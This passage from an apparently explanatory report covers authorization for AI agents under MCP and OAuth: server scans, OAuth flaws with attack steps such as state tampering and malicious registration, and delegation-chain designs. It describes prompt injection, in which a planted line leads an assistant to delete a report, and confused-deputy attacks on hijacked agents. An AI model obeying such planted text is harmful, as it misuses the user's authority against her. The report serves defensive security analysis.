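Authorization servers may also issue refresh tokens, which a client exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. Short-lived access tokens limit the damage if one is stolen, but a recently issued token does not mean that Ana recently agreed to anything.

Suppose Ana approves deletion on Monday so that the assistant can clear out old drafts. On Thursday it opens the third-quarter report, and a line planted in the text leads it to request the report's deletion. The assistant refreshed its token that morning, so the token has not expired. The token also names Ana, has the right audience and includes `files:delete`, so every OAuth check passes. The record shows that Ana let the assistant delete files on Monday, but not that she wanted this report deleted on Thursday.

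Dissanayaka points out that OAuth obtains consent once, while an agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. In the earlier formula, a broad scope keeps every deletion in *D* for as long as the grant lasts. Rich Authorization Requests could limit the grant to the drafts folder, and a server could ask Ana for fresh confirmation before each deletion. Either way, the tool server needs rules beyond the scope. Relying on a token's scopes without further authorization logic on the server is a common mistake, according to Model Context Protocol's guidance.

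### How the rules changed, and where they do not apply

The first core specification of the Model Context Protocol left out authentication and authorization, though clients and servers could agree on their own method (Model Context Protocol, 2024). The March 2025 revision introduced OAuth and gave an example in which the tool server also issued the tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). According to Parecki (2025), the June revision meant that tool servers no longer had to issue tokens or log users in.

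| Version | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | No rules in the core protocol |
| 2025-03-26 | OAuth added, PKCE required, dynamic registration recommended |
| 2025-06-18 | Tool servers publish which authorization server to use, and clients must send the `resource` parameter |
| 2025-11-25 | Client ID metadata documents recommended, and servers can request further scopes when a call needs them |
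| 2026-07-28 | Clients must check `iss` when present and keep credentials separate for each issuer, and dynamic registration is deprecated |

The March text already required PKCE for all clients, although Dissanayaka dates the requirement to November 2025. Tabata notes that the 2026 changes apply long-established OAuth practice and introduce no new concepts. The Model Context Protocol keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months, so older methods will remain in use for some time.

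Because authorization is optional, a tool server may answer the assistant's first request without returning a 401, showing a consent page or checking a token. Servers that use authorization over HTTP "should" follow the rules, which is weaker than "must". How many live servers do so has to be measured separately.

Local servers that use stdio should also skip this procedure and instead take credentials, such as API keys, from their environment. These keys may work for months, and MCP provides no consent page or audience check for them.

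The procedure also depends on how well the authorization server authenticates Ana, which MCP leaves to the server's operator. If `login.example` accepted an email address as proof of identity, as ServiceNow's platform did, a stranger could log in as Ana, approve the request and receive a token that passes every later check.

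## How live MCP servers authenticate their callers

MCP lets each operator decide whether to use OAuth, and anyone can find out what the operator chose by connecting to the server. Two large studies did this in 2026, measuring different things in different samples. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, published in May by Huijun Zhou and colleagues, found no authentication on 40.55% of the live servers it counted. *Exposed by Design*, published in August by the independent security researcher Nicolás Padilla, found that 91.8% of audited servers lacked OAuth.

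### A count of 7,973 live servers

Zhou and colleagues searched Shodan and FOFA, two search engines for internet-connected devices and services, for signs of MCP, such as the session ID header, and excluded ordinary web pages. They found 28,715 candidate endpoints, each a unique combination of network address and port. Their program sent every candidate an `initialize` message and kept the 7,973 that replied as an MCP server would. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one false positive. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be about 5%, which would not change the overall findings.

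| What the server requires | Servers | Share | What this can show about the caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% | nothing |
| OAuth access token | 2,428 | 30.45% | the user and the client, if the token names both |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% | that the caller has the key |

A server that uses static keys can tell its users apart only if each has a different key. Static keys may be enough for a server with a single user, where they are common.

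The percentages count endpoints, and one service can have several. When the researchers examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely, they discarded 387 as duplicates, such as multiple addresses for one deployment. They also found 32 that required no authentication after all. The other groups probably contain duplicates too, so the split among distinct services could differ.

The method may also overrepresent open servers. A protected server can reject the `initialize` message with a bare 401, and a program that keeps only well-formed MCP replies might therefore leave out that server. The program recognised thousands of protected servers, but nobody knows how many it missed.

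### A customer database without a login

An open server does no harm if it offers only public information. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations, apparently with no sensitive data. They do not report how many they examined, so the share of the 3,233 that expose something valuable is unknown.

One server in the selection gave access to a company's customer records. The company intended it for internal use but had not set up authentication, so anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers reported the problem, which is listed as CVE-2025-61510.

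An attacker needed even less here than in the ServiceNow case. The company presumably had a rule that only employees could see these records, but its server could not enforce it because it did not authenticate its callers.

### Nine missing checks

A server that requires a login may still implement it insecurely. Zhou and colleagues tested OAuth on 119 servers, using GitHub Copilot in the code editor VS Code as the client. They routed its traffic through Burp Suite, a program for inspecting and altering web requests, and used a plugin to look for nine types of flaw. Some were visible in the recorded traffic. For most of the others, the plugin changed a request to see whether the server would accept it. The researchers confirmed each reported flaw by hand and did not access real users' data.

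All 119 servers had at least one flaw.

| Category | Flaw | What nobody checked or ensured | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic client registration | Malicious registration | that a new client's redirect address is acceptable | 114 |
| Dynamic client registration | Blind client trust | that the client ID belongs to a registered client | 12 |
| Delegated authorization | Layer inconsistency | that PKCE also protects the login at the downstream service | 12 |
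| Delegated authorization | Nested context pollution | that nobody has changed the return address inside `state` | 7 |
| Open client environment | PKCE downgrade | that the login request includes a hashed PKCE secret | 81 |
| Open client environment | Consent page bypass | that the user can see the redirect address | 72 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | Open redirect | that the redirect address matches the registered one | 28 |
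| Common OAuth mistakes | Weak state | that `state` is present and unpredictable | 3 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | Code replay | that nobody has already used the authorization code | 6 |

The `state` value is a string that the client sends with a login request and expects back with the result. If it is random, the client can recognise and reject the result of a login it did not start. An "open client environment" is a place where a client cannot keep a long-term secret, such as a user's own machine.

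Registration flaws affected 96.6% of the 119 servers, open-client flaws 85.7%, common OAuth mistakes 28.6% and delegation flaws 15.1%. Delegation flaws can occur only on the 81 servers that send users to another service's login, and 18 of these (22%) had one. About a third of all the servers had flaws in at least three categories. The paper gives a total of 325 flaws, but its counts for the nine types add up to 335, and it does not explain the difference.

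The most common flaw lets anyone register a client with any redirect address, so an attacker who persuades Ana to approve a login can have her authorization code sent to their own website. The redirect address is her best warning, but 72 servers did not show it. Because

114 + 72 − 119 = 67,

at least 67 servers both accepted any redirect address and hid it from the user.

Nested context pollution is a rarer attack, but users are less likely to notice it. Zhou and colleagues found it on a server that manages databases.

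1. The attacker starts a login at the tool server and receives a link to another company's login page. The `state` value in the link contains the address to which the tool server will eventually send the user.
2. The attacker decodes `state`, replaces that address with their own, encodes it again and sends the link to Ana.
3. Ana logs in on the other company's genuine page and approves.
4. The other company returns an authorization code and the altered `state` to the tool server.
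5. The tool server reads the address in `state` and forwards Ana's code to the attacker.

The tool server could prevent this by storing the address and putting only a random reference to it in `state`. An unsigned `requestState` has the same weakness.

PKCE downgrade is probably less serious than its count of 81 suggests. These servers accept login requests without PKCE, or with a weaker option in which the client sends the secret itself instead of a hash. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack on a document server that also accepted unregistered redirect addresses. The attacker sends a victim a login link with the attacker's redirect address and no PKCE hash. Checking the redirect address would have stopped this attack, but requiring PKCE would not, because the attacker starts the login and could use their own secret. A server that does not require PKCE puts Ana at risk mainly if her assistant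 breaks MCP's rules by omitting it, or if an attacker can alter the assistant's request.

The researchers received nine CVE IDs for the flaws they reported. Seven concern open registration, one concerns the document server, and one concerns the customer database, which did not use OAuth.

### What "every server" covers

The 119 servers are 4.9% of the OAuth servers in the count. They are not a random sample, because the researchers needed servers on which they could register a client automatically and complete a login.

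| Step | Servers |
|---|---|
| Servers with OAuth | 2,428 |
| Servers that advertise dynamic registration | 1,118 |
| Duplicates | −387 |
| No authentication required | −32 |
| Registration did not work | −50 |
| Connection or execution failed | −207 |
| Strict enterprise access controls | −316 |
| Login result returned without any action by the user | −7 |
| Tested | 119 |

The first selection largely explains why registration flaws were so common. A server that lets unknown clients register will often accept whatever redirect address they supply. The 1,310 OAuth servers that did not advertise dynamic registration did not have this weakness. The selection does not explain the open-client flaws found in 102 of the 119, because those can occur however a client registers.

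Enterprise access controls are another reason for caution. After excluding duplicates and servers that required no authentication, the researchers had 699 servers with dynamic registration. They could not test 316 of these (45%) because of strict access controls. Companies that restrict who can connect may also configure OAuth more carefully, but the study cannot show whether they do.

Finding at least one flaw in every server is also less unusual than it sounds. Zhou and colleagues cite OAuch, a 2022 study of OAuth providers outside MCP, in which 97 of 100 providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. PKCE downgrade attacks worked against 43% of the providers that supported PKCE and 68.1% of the 119 MCP servers. The MCP servers seem more vulnerable to this attack, although the two samples differ.

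The result is good evidence that mistakes are normal among OAuth servers that let unknown clients register and that outsiders can test. It does not show how common mistakes are among all OAuth servers.

### Why the second scan found 91.8%

Padilla collected candidate MCP servers from eleven sources, including Shodan, FOFA, software registries and MCP directories, in four runs between July 15 and 24, and confirmed 640 distinct servers. Padilla's testing program, Corvus, audited 414 of them, and 380 of those lacked OAuth.

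Padilla's method made a high figure likely. Padilla counted a server as confirmed only if it completed the MCP handshake, and excluded servers that answered with an authentication error. According to the study's ethics section, all the servers tested had no authentication requirement. The audit would therefore have excluded a server that requires an OAuth token from the first request, as Ana's file tool server does. Zhou and colleagues included such servers if they recognised them as MCP servers.

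A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *n* be the share of servers without OAuth, *o* the share with it, and *k* the chance that an OAuth server enters the audit relative to the chance for any other server. The share without OAuth among audited servers is then

*n* / (*n* + *k* × *o*).

In the first study, 69.55% of servers lacked OAuth (*n*), including those with static keys, and 30.45% had it (*o*). With these values, the formula gives 91.8% when *k* is about 0.2, so the two results would agree if OAuth servers were about a fifth as likely as others to enter the audit. The exclusion rule alone could therefore account for the gap, but the calculation does not prove that it did, because the studies also used different sources and took place months apart.

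Padilla's paper in places calls the 91.8% of servers without OAuth "unauthenticated", although some of them used static tokens or API keys. A more useful figure comes from the July 21 run, in which 106 of the 464 servers confirmed that day let callers use tools without any credential.

| | Zhou and colleagues | *Exposed by Design* |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 69.55% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |
| No credential of any kind | 40.55% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 |

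Padilla's rate is lower on the second measure, possibly because Padilla counted servers that required no credential for a tool call, while Zhou and colleagues classified servers by whether they exposed their tool interface. Some servers let anyone see the list of tools but require a credential to use them.

### Tools that run commands

An open server is most dangerous if its tools can run any command on the machine. Padilla reports 687 unauthenticated tool instances of this kind in the pool of 640 servers. Each tool on a server counts as one instance, so a single server may have many. The paper gives its highest severity rating to servers with unauthenticated command execution. It counts 17, 41 and 35 of these servers in the last three runs, so the 687 instances probably come from a small part of the pool.

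Corvus recognised these tools by their names, descriptions and parameters. Padilla sent only harmless test commands, so the figure mainly shows what servers advertised, and some may not work as described. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, a report by the internet-scanning company Censys, describes a server that appeared to expose a company's database settings and API keys but was probably a decoy for attackers or a test.

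Censys also counted 687 services with system-control tools among the 12,520 MCP services it could reach in April. The match with the 687 in Padilla's paper may be a coincidence. Padilla's figure deserves caution because the paper does not break it down by server. Censys's narrower count is easier to interpret. It found about 90 servers with tools named `run_command`, `shell_exec` or similar, but did not try to run any of these tools.

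Even the smaller numbers are serious, because if Ana's company put such a server on the internet without authentication, a stranger could call the tool directly without hijacking her assistant.

### Defaults and the choice of sample

Padilla attributes the missing authentication more to defaults than to careless developers. MCP began with local servers, which the operating system separates from outsiders. Its development tools later made it easy to put a server on the internet but did not require authentication. Padilla compares this to the databases Redis and Elasticsearch, which once accepted unauthenticated network connections by default, and recommends keeping authentication on unless a developer explicitly switches it off.

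Evidence from hosting platforms fits this explanation. For *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) took server addresses from the official MCP registry and from Smithery, a commercial platform that puts a login gateway in front of the servers it hosts.

| Source of the address | Reachable | Demanded authentication | Open | Connection failed later |
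|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smithery | 56 | 53 | 0 | 3 |
| Official registry | 20 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Both | 76 | 63 | 7 | 6 |

A scan of Smithery alone would suggest that nearly every MCP server requires authentication. The sample is small, and operators who care about security may prefer such a platform, so this does not prove that the default caused the difference. Sohail says the Smithery servers enforce OAuth with PKCE. But a refusal shows only that a server requires a credential, and the tests by Zhou and colleagues show that many other checks can still be missing.

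Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Shodan and FOFA may miss servers behind networks like Cloudflare's, which relays traffic for many websites. In Sohail's sample, 65 of the 76 reachable servers were on Cloudflare's network. If servers behind such networks require authentication more often than others, the share without authentication across the internet is lower than the 40.55% found in the larger count.

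The number of open servers is probably well above 3,233. Censys's scanner obtained a list of tools from 11,379 services, though many are near copies and one address hosted 177 services. Censys cannot say what share of all MCP servers these are, because its scanner identifies a service by a successful handshake.

Samples like these also make it hard to identify trends. The security company Knostic earlier found 1,862 exposed servers and checked 119 by hand, not the same 119 that Zhou and colleagues tested. All of them listed their tools without authentication. The fall from 100% to 40.55% may not reflect progress, because the two teams selected their servers differently. Servers also come and go. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 no longer responded three days later.

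These scans are better evidence of exposure than Huang and colleagues' analysis of code, because an outsider reached each server over the internet. None of them covers stdio servers or servers on private company networks.

### After the July 2026 revision

Both studies collected their data before the revision of July 28, and no published scan of live servers appears to have measured authentication since then. The closest is *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), which downloaded the official registry in August and searched the source code of 14,353 servers for signs of weakness. The search flagged 9.57% for unauthenticated network exposure. Of 42 such findings checked by hand, 30 were correct, which lowers the estimate to about 6.8%.

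That figure does not show an improvement on 40.55%. Kraishan did not contact running servers, and the registry also contains servers that people install and run locally. Only 35.9% of its version records give a remote address. The snapshot was taken only weeks after the revision, so most developers would have had little time to respond.

Two other recent datasets do not fill the gap either. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) collected 78,302 candidate server projects, but it exported its data in June and probed only servers it could reach without credentials. *MCPGuard* (2026) reports tests of 32 public servers from companies such as Adobe, Google and Microsoft. All 32 accepted malformed information during the handshake, but the tests did not examine how the servers authenticate callers.

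If repeated now, the scans by Padilla and by Zhou and colleagues would miss servers that support only the new version of the protocol. Both scans recognised servers by their replies to `initialize`, which the revision removed. A new scan would have to send requests in both formats and count a demand for credentials as a result, not as a failed connection.

The revision gives operators of open servers little reason to add a login, because it keeps authorization optional. Its effect on registration may be more visible. As servers replace dynamic registration with client ID metadata documents, the most common flaw among the 119 should become rarer, at least on servers that accept these documents only from domains they trust.

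## Passing a user's authority through several agents

So far Ana's assistant has called tools itself, but many assistants hand part of a job to other agents. Suppose Ana asks how revenue changed over the year. The assistant gives the job to a research agent, which calls the file store for the quarterly reports. This example leaves out a tool server between them to keep the chain short. The research agent needs a credential for this call, and the kind of credential determines how much information about the request is available to the file store.

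### Three credentials for the same request

The company could give all its agents one service account with a shared key. It could let the research agent impersonate Ana, using a token that identifies only her. Or it could record the delegation in the token, which then identifies Ana as the user, the research agent as the agent acting for her, and the assistant as the agent that gave it the job.

| What the file store can find out | Shared service account | Impersonation | Recorded delegation |
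|---|---|---|---|
| The user | unknown | Ana | Ana |
| The agent that sent the request | unknown | unknown | research agent |
| The agent that passed on the job | unknown | unknown | assistant |
| The permissions it can apply | the account's | Ana's | Ana's and the research agent's |
| The name for its log | service account | Ana | research agent, for Ana |

With the shared account, an agent working for the contractor can read everything that an agent working for Ana can. Impersonation is better because the file store can apply Ana's permissions, and the token can still have a narrow scope and a short lifetime. But the file store cannot treat an agent more strictly than it treats Ana, because their requests look the same.

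The difference is clearest when the company discovers that someone has hijacked the research agent. If the agents share an account, the company has to replace the key for all of them. Under impersonation, the file store can block the research agent only by blocking Ana too. With recorded delegation, it can block the research agent while Ana and the assistant keep working.

### Trading one token for another

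The research agent can't forward the token it received from the assistant, because the file store is not that token's audience. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) defines the standard way to exchange it for one that the file store will accept. This standard, RFC 8693, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards.

1. The assistant calls the research agent with a token that identifies Ana as the user and the assistant as the actor, the party acting for her. Its audience is the research agent.
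2. The research agent sends this token to the company's authorization server, `login.example`, as the *subject token*, which shows whom the request is for. It adds an *actor token*, which identifies the research agent itself, and names the file store as the service it wants to call.
3. `login.example` validates both tokens and checks the company's rules on who may act for whom. The subject token can help here with a `may_act` claim, which names a party that may act for Ana.
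4. `login.example` issues a new token for the file store.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://store.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "exp": 1791370800,
  "act": {
    "sub": "research-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` identifies the subject, Ana. The outer `act` identifies the current actor, and the `act` nested inside it identifies the previous actor. Each further exchange can add a level, so the first agent in the chain is the most deeply nested.

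The standard lets the authorization server decide whether to record any of this. If the research agent sends no actor token, it can only get an impersonation token. A company can therefore use token exchange throughout and still have no record of its agents.

The standard also does not require authority to shrink. Let *D*₁ be the actions and resources that Ana delegated to the assistant, and *D*₂ those that the research agent receives. The company will normally want

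*D*₂ ⊆ *D*₁,

but the authorization server's own rules have to ensure it. If they let the research agent request `files:delete` when the assistant had only `files:read`, the file store would receive a valid token for an action that Ana never delegated.

Withdrawing permission is harder too. As Jones explains, an exchange is a one-time event that creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the first does not necessarily revoke the second. Suppose `login.example` checks Ana's permission when it issues the first token, but at later exchanges checks only that the incoming token is still valid. If a withdrawal takes time *d* to reach `login.example` and the tokens in a chain last *L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₖ, the last agent may keep its access for up to

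*d* + *L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₖ.

With two five-minute tokens, the limit is ten minutes plus *d*. If `login.example` rechecks Ana's permission at every exchange, the limit falls to *d* + *L*ₖ.

### Why earlier agents do not affect the decision

Under the token exchange standard, a service that receives a token must base its access decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". In Ana's case, the file store may consider Ana, the scope and the research agent, but not the assistant.

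This matters if the company distrusts an agent in the middle of the chain. Suppose the assistant passes the job to the contractor's agent, which passes it to the research agent, but the company does not want the contractor's agent involved with finance reports. The file store receives a token that lists all three agents. The store's rules permit Ana and the research agent, and the standard forbids the store from refusing the request because the contractor's agent was involved.

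The company can apply its rule earlier, when the research agent asks to exchange the token it got from the contractor's agent. That token still names the contractor's agent as the current actor, so `login.example` can refuse the exchange. If it doesn't, the contractor's agent moves into the nested record, where it no longer affects access decisions. The authorization server therefore has to check every handover as it happens.

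With this restriction, the file store doesn't need rules for every possible route through the company's agents. If the research agent read the wrong files, investigators can still use the nested record to see which agent gave it the job, as long as `login.example` preserved the entries.

### When another company runs the file store

Token exchange is simple if the file store accepts tokens from `login.example`. A file store that belongs to another company usually accepts only tokens from its own authorization server, here `auth.store.example`. Under ordinary OAuth, Ana would have to log in there and approve the assistant's access.

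*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes how the company's identity provider can vouch for her instead. The method, ID-JAG, builds on single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for many applications. Both the assistant and the file store must already rely on `login.example` for single sign-on.

1. Ana logs in to the assistant through `login.example`. The assistant receives an ID token, a signed statement about her and her login.
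2. The assistant sends the ID token back to `login.example` and asks for a grant addressed to `auth.store.example`.
3. `login.example` checks that it issued the ID token for this assistant and that the company's administrators allow the assistant to use the file store for Ana. It then signs a grant that identifies Ana, the assistant and `auth.store.example`.
4. The assistant presents the grant to `auth.store.example` and authenticates with its own credentials. `auth.store.example` checks that it is the grant's audience and that the assistant is the client in the grant.
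5. `auth.store.example` applies its own rules and issues an access token, possibly with fewer permissions than the grant allows.

Ana sees no consent page at the file store, which removes one of the requests that people approve by reflex. The Agentic AI Foundation calls this habit a serious security risk. But it also means that the administrators delegate instead of Ana. They decide in advance what the assistant may do for everyone in her position, so the grant is evidence of the company's policy, not of anything Ana asked for.

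An access token can also outlast the user's own access. In the draft's examples, the grant expires after five minutes, but the access token obtained with it lasts 24 hours. If the company withdrew Ana's access in `login.example` just after the exchange, a file store that relied on the token alone would keep serving the assistant for up to a day.

ID-JAG is already in use, although the IETF has not finished it. The current draft, from the IETF's OAuth working group, is dated May 21, 2026, and expires on November 22. Parecki and colleagues intend it to become a standard, but its details may still change. MCP uses ID-JAG in an optional extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which became stable in June, according to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026). Model Context Protocol names Okta as the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic's Claude products and the code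 editor VS Code support it as clients, and Asana, Atlassian, Figma and several other companies support it on their servers. Both of MCP's authorization extensions are off by default and need explicit support in the client, according to Model Context Protocol.

ID-JAG covers only part of a chain of agents. `login.example` issued Ana's ID token for the assistant, so it must reject that token if the research agent presents it. Ana would have to log in to the research agent separately, or the company would have to use another mechanism between the two agents. The assistant also can't reuse its grant at a second company's authorization server.

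The draft also does not settle how to record the agents. A client may send an actor token with its request, but the draft does not specify how the identity provider should check it or whether the grant should include an `act` claim. Parecki and colleagues warn that a client might combine Ana's genuine token with an unrelated actor token and so obtain a grant that exaggerates that actor's authority, a danger that future rules must address.

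### Which program is running, and who holds the token

A token that identifies Ana and the research agent doesn't prove that the research agent sent it. The file store needs to check that the sender is the party that received the token from the authorization server. Before issuing the token, the authorization server needs to verify that the program requesting it is the research agent.

Workload identity lets the authorization server verify which program is requesting a token. The SPIFFE credential of a running process contains a name such as `spiffe://company.example/research-agent`. If `login.example` accepts such credentials, the research agent can use one as its actor token, and another program can't obtain a token in the agent's name just by claiming to be the agent. Authenticating the program also limits the damage from a stolen token. Jones warns that if an authorization server exchanges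 tokens without authenticating the client, anyone who steals one token can trade it for others.

Proof of possession lets the file store check that the client presenting a token is the one it was issued to. One of the two common methods is mutual TLS, in which the client presents a certificate as well as the server; in an ordinary encrypted web connection, only the server does. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the client's certificate in the token, and the file store compares it with the certificate on the connection. The client can use a SPIFFE certificate for this, so one credential can both identify the program and protect its tokens.

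DPoP, which makes the client sign each request, needs no client certificate. Parecki and colleagues show how it can protect an ID-JAG grant.

1. The assistant creates a private and a public key. When it asks `login.example` for the grant, it includes a proof signed with the private key, along with the public key *K*.
2. `login.example` checks the proof and puts the hash of the public key, *t* = SHA-256(*K*), in the grant.
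3. The assistant presents the grant to `auth.store.example` with a new proof.
4. `auth.store.example` hashes the public key in the new proof and continues only if the result equals *t*. It can then tie the access token to the same key.

A thief who copies the grant can send their own public key, but its hash will differ from *t*. If the thief sends no proof, `auth.store.example` must refuse the grant. Step 2 is the weak point, because `login.example` might ignore the proof and issue an ordinary grant without warning. Parecki and colleagues therefore recommend that the client check that the grant contains the right hash.

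Tying a token to a key also stops agents from passing tokens along informally. If the assistant gives the research agent its token but not its private key, the file store rejects the research agent's request. The research agent has to obtain its own token through an exchange, where the authorization server can narrow the permissions and record the handover.

Neither technique detects a hijacked agent, which still has its genuine credential and key.

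### A chain that each agent signs

Under token exchange, an agent must contact the authorization server every time it passes on authority. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which agents record and narrow the authority themselves. The token is a chain of signed blocks in Biscuit, an existing format that lets any holder add restrictions but not remove them.

The person or system that starts the job signs the first block, which lists the permitted tools, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of handovers. Each agent that passes the job on adds a block that identifies the next agent, states the purpose and sets the same or tighter limits. The service at the end verifies the whole chain.

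Suppose the research agent starts a short-lived helper to fetch one report. The spending limits here come from Prakash's own example.

| Block | Signed by | Passes authority to | Tools | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | company's system, for Ana | assistant | read, list, edit | $5.00 |
| 1 | assistant | research agent | read, list | $0.50 |
| 2 | research agent | helper | read | $0.10 |

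If *S*₀, *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sets of tools in the three blocks, the helper may use only the tools that appear in all of them:

*S*₀ ∩ *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ = {read, list, edit} ∩ {read, list} ∩ {read} = {read}.

The helper sends its request to the file store with the complete token. The file store looks up the company's public key, verifies the signatures, and checks the expiry time and the number of handovers. It then checks the requested tool against every block. The helper can read the file, but block 2 prevents it from listing the folder, which the research agent could have done. If the helper adds a block that grants itself the edit tool, the file store rejects the token because that block grants more than the one before it.

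The limits are weaker than they may appear in the table. AIP's simplest set of rules restricts which tools an agent may use but not which files, so the helper could read any file that the file store's own rules allow. Restricting it to the third-quarter report requires one of the protocol's more complex rule sets. The spending limit applies to each token separately, and the verifier does not add up what agents have spent. The research agent could start 20 helpers with $0.10 each and commit $2.00, four times its own limit, without any token failing verification.

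The last agent can also sign a final block that records the result and the cost. That signature shows which agent made the report but not whether the report is true, unless someone else checks the work and signs as well.

### How Prakash tested the protocol

Prakash ran six attacks against the protocol, 100 times each. For comparison, he ran them against a system with no authentication and one with ordinary signed JSON Web Tokens.

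| Attack | AIP | Ordinary signed token | No authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a tool outside the grant | blocked | blocked | succeeded |
| Pass on authority too many times | blocked | succeeded | succeeded |
| Present an expired token | blocked | blocked | succeeded |
| Present a token signed with the wrong key | blocked | blocked | succeeded |
| Leave the purpose empty | blocked | succeeded | succeeded |
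| Alter the token | blocked | blocked | succeeded |

AIP rejected all 600 attempts, but this is weaker evidence than the total suggests. The attempts were six attacks repeated 100 times each, which adds little, and they test whether the software enforces its own rules. The ordinary token failed only on a handover limit and a purpose field, both AIP rules that the comparison system had not adopted. A dishonest agent can also pass the purpose check easily, because it can write any purpose.

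The timings support the design better. Checking a token with five handovers took less than a millisecond. In ten runs with two agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to jobs that took about 2.7 seconds, or less than 0.1%. Prakash ran these tests on a single computer, so they don't include real network delays, such as the time it takes to fetch another company's public key.

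The protocol uses bearer tokens, so anyone who steals one can use it until it expires. Version 1 has no working way to revoke a token, so it relies on lifetimes of less than an hour.

### Does OAuth record a delegation chain?

OAuth tokens can contain a delegation chain, using the nested actor claims that Jones defined for this purpose in 2020. The token for Ana's research agent above contains such a chain. Prakash argues for a new protocol partly by claiming that OAuth tokens contain no delegation chain and that token exchange produces a new token with no record of the original, but both claims are wrong about the standard.

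An ordinary OAuth access token doesn't record the chain of agents through which a user's authority passed, and token exchange makes that record optional. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard allows nested actors but has no common rules for preserving and validating the path over several exchanges. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds a similar gap in how different kinds of token represent actors. Both are individual proposals for filling these gaps within OAuth, so the gaps alone are not a reason to replace it.

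| | Token exchange | AIP with chained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs the record of a handover | authorization server | agent that hands over the job |
| Is the record compulsory? | no | yes |
| Who can narrow the authority | authorization server | any agent that holds the token |
| How earlier handovers affect the final decision | only through the permissions in the new token | every earlier limit applies |
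| Revocation before expiry | depends on the implementation | not available in version 1 |

With token exchange, the file store has to trust the authorization server to have recorded each handover correctly. With AIP, it can verify each agent's signature itself, and an agent can pass on part of its authority without contacting a server. But the company then loses a central place to refuse a handover or notice that Ana has changed departments. For agents inside one company, which already runs an authorization server, token exchange with compulsory actor claims is probably easier. AIP is more useful when agents belong to organisations that share no such server. Prakash has not compared AIP with a working OAuth system and lists that as future work.

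### Eight requirements for a hijacked agent

These methods cover different parts of the problem. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) try to specify what a complete system would need. They assume that an attacker fully controls the model's output and ask whether the system can still keep the agent within the authority it received. Both work for VotalAI, and their paper promotes the company's security product for agents, LLM Shield, as an implementation of the same principles.

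They derive eight requirements and rate existing standards against them. The table gives their ratings for the methods discussed here.

| Requirement | Token exchange | SPIFFE | DPoP or mutual TLS | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every handover traces back to a person's grant | yes | partly | no | yes |
| 2. Each handover can only narrow authority | partly | no | no | yes |
| 3. A credential works only for the software that received it | no | yes | yes | partly |
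| 4. Credentials are short-lived | yes | yes | no | partly |
| 5. Keys and secrets change automatically | no | yes | no | no |
| 6. Revocation quickly reaches every enforcement point | no | partly | no | partly |
| 7. A tamper-evident log links every privileged action to its delegation chain | partly | no | no | partly |
| 8. Something other than the model makes the decision | no | no | no | yes |

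No single method in the table meets every requirement. Combining them covers most of the requirements, but none of the methods, nor any of the other standards that Dantuluri and Sundi rated, scores higher than "partly" on revocation or logging. A company therefore has to build much of its revocation and logging itself.

The ratings are the two researchers' own reading of the specifications and are not always consistent. In one table, they credit MCP with partial support for changing keys and for revocation but none for logging, and in another these ratings are reversed.

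They also examined three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none meets any of the eight requirements by default. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, and inspected the code of the other two. The finding is plausible, since these toolkits leave authorization to the developer. MCP did somewhat better because its authorization rules use OAuth, but it doesn't require each agent to pass on less authority than it received.

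Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker to show that the requirements can be met together. The broker is a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. At each handover, it issues a new short-lived token that covers only the smaller task and works only for the next agent's workload identity. The broker also checks every tool call and logs the delegation chain. Revoking a token also disables the tokens derived from it.

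In 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked agent with a broad bearer token could perform all 8,100 actions in the test environment. With the broker, it could perform an average of 1.5. That average reflects how small the researchers made the tasks, so it will be higher at a company that delegates larger tasks. More generally, the number of actions a hijacked agent can perform with the broker depends on its task and does not grow as the company adds tools.

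The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens and resisted 11 attacks on its design. Rejecting most of these forgeries is weak evidence of security, because any working signature check rejects random or altered tokens. In a further test, the broker accepted a request from an attacker who had both a stolen token and the victim's workload credential, as the researchers expected. Protection against token theft therefore depends on keeping that credential secure.

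Dantuluri and Sundi report that the broker blocks confused-deputy attacks, which they define as planted text leading an agent to misuse authority it legitimately holds. Like any permission check, the broker can stop such an attack only if the misuse exceeds what the task permits.

They have not released their test implementation, so other researchers cannot repeat the results or look for attacks the two missed. The implementation has not run with a live model or inside any of the toolkits they criticise. The measurements come from this small program, not from LLM Shield, so they are no evidence of how well the commercial product works.

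## Two gateways that check every tool call

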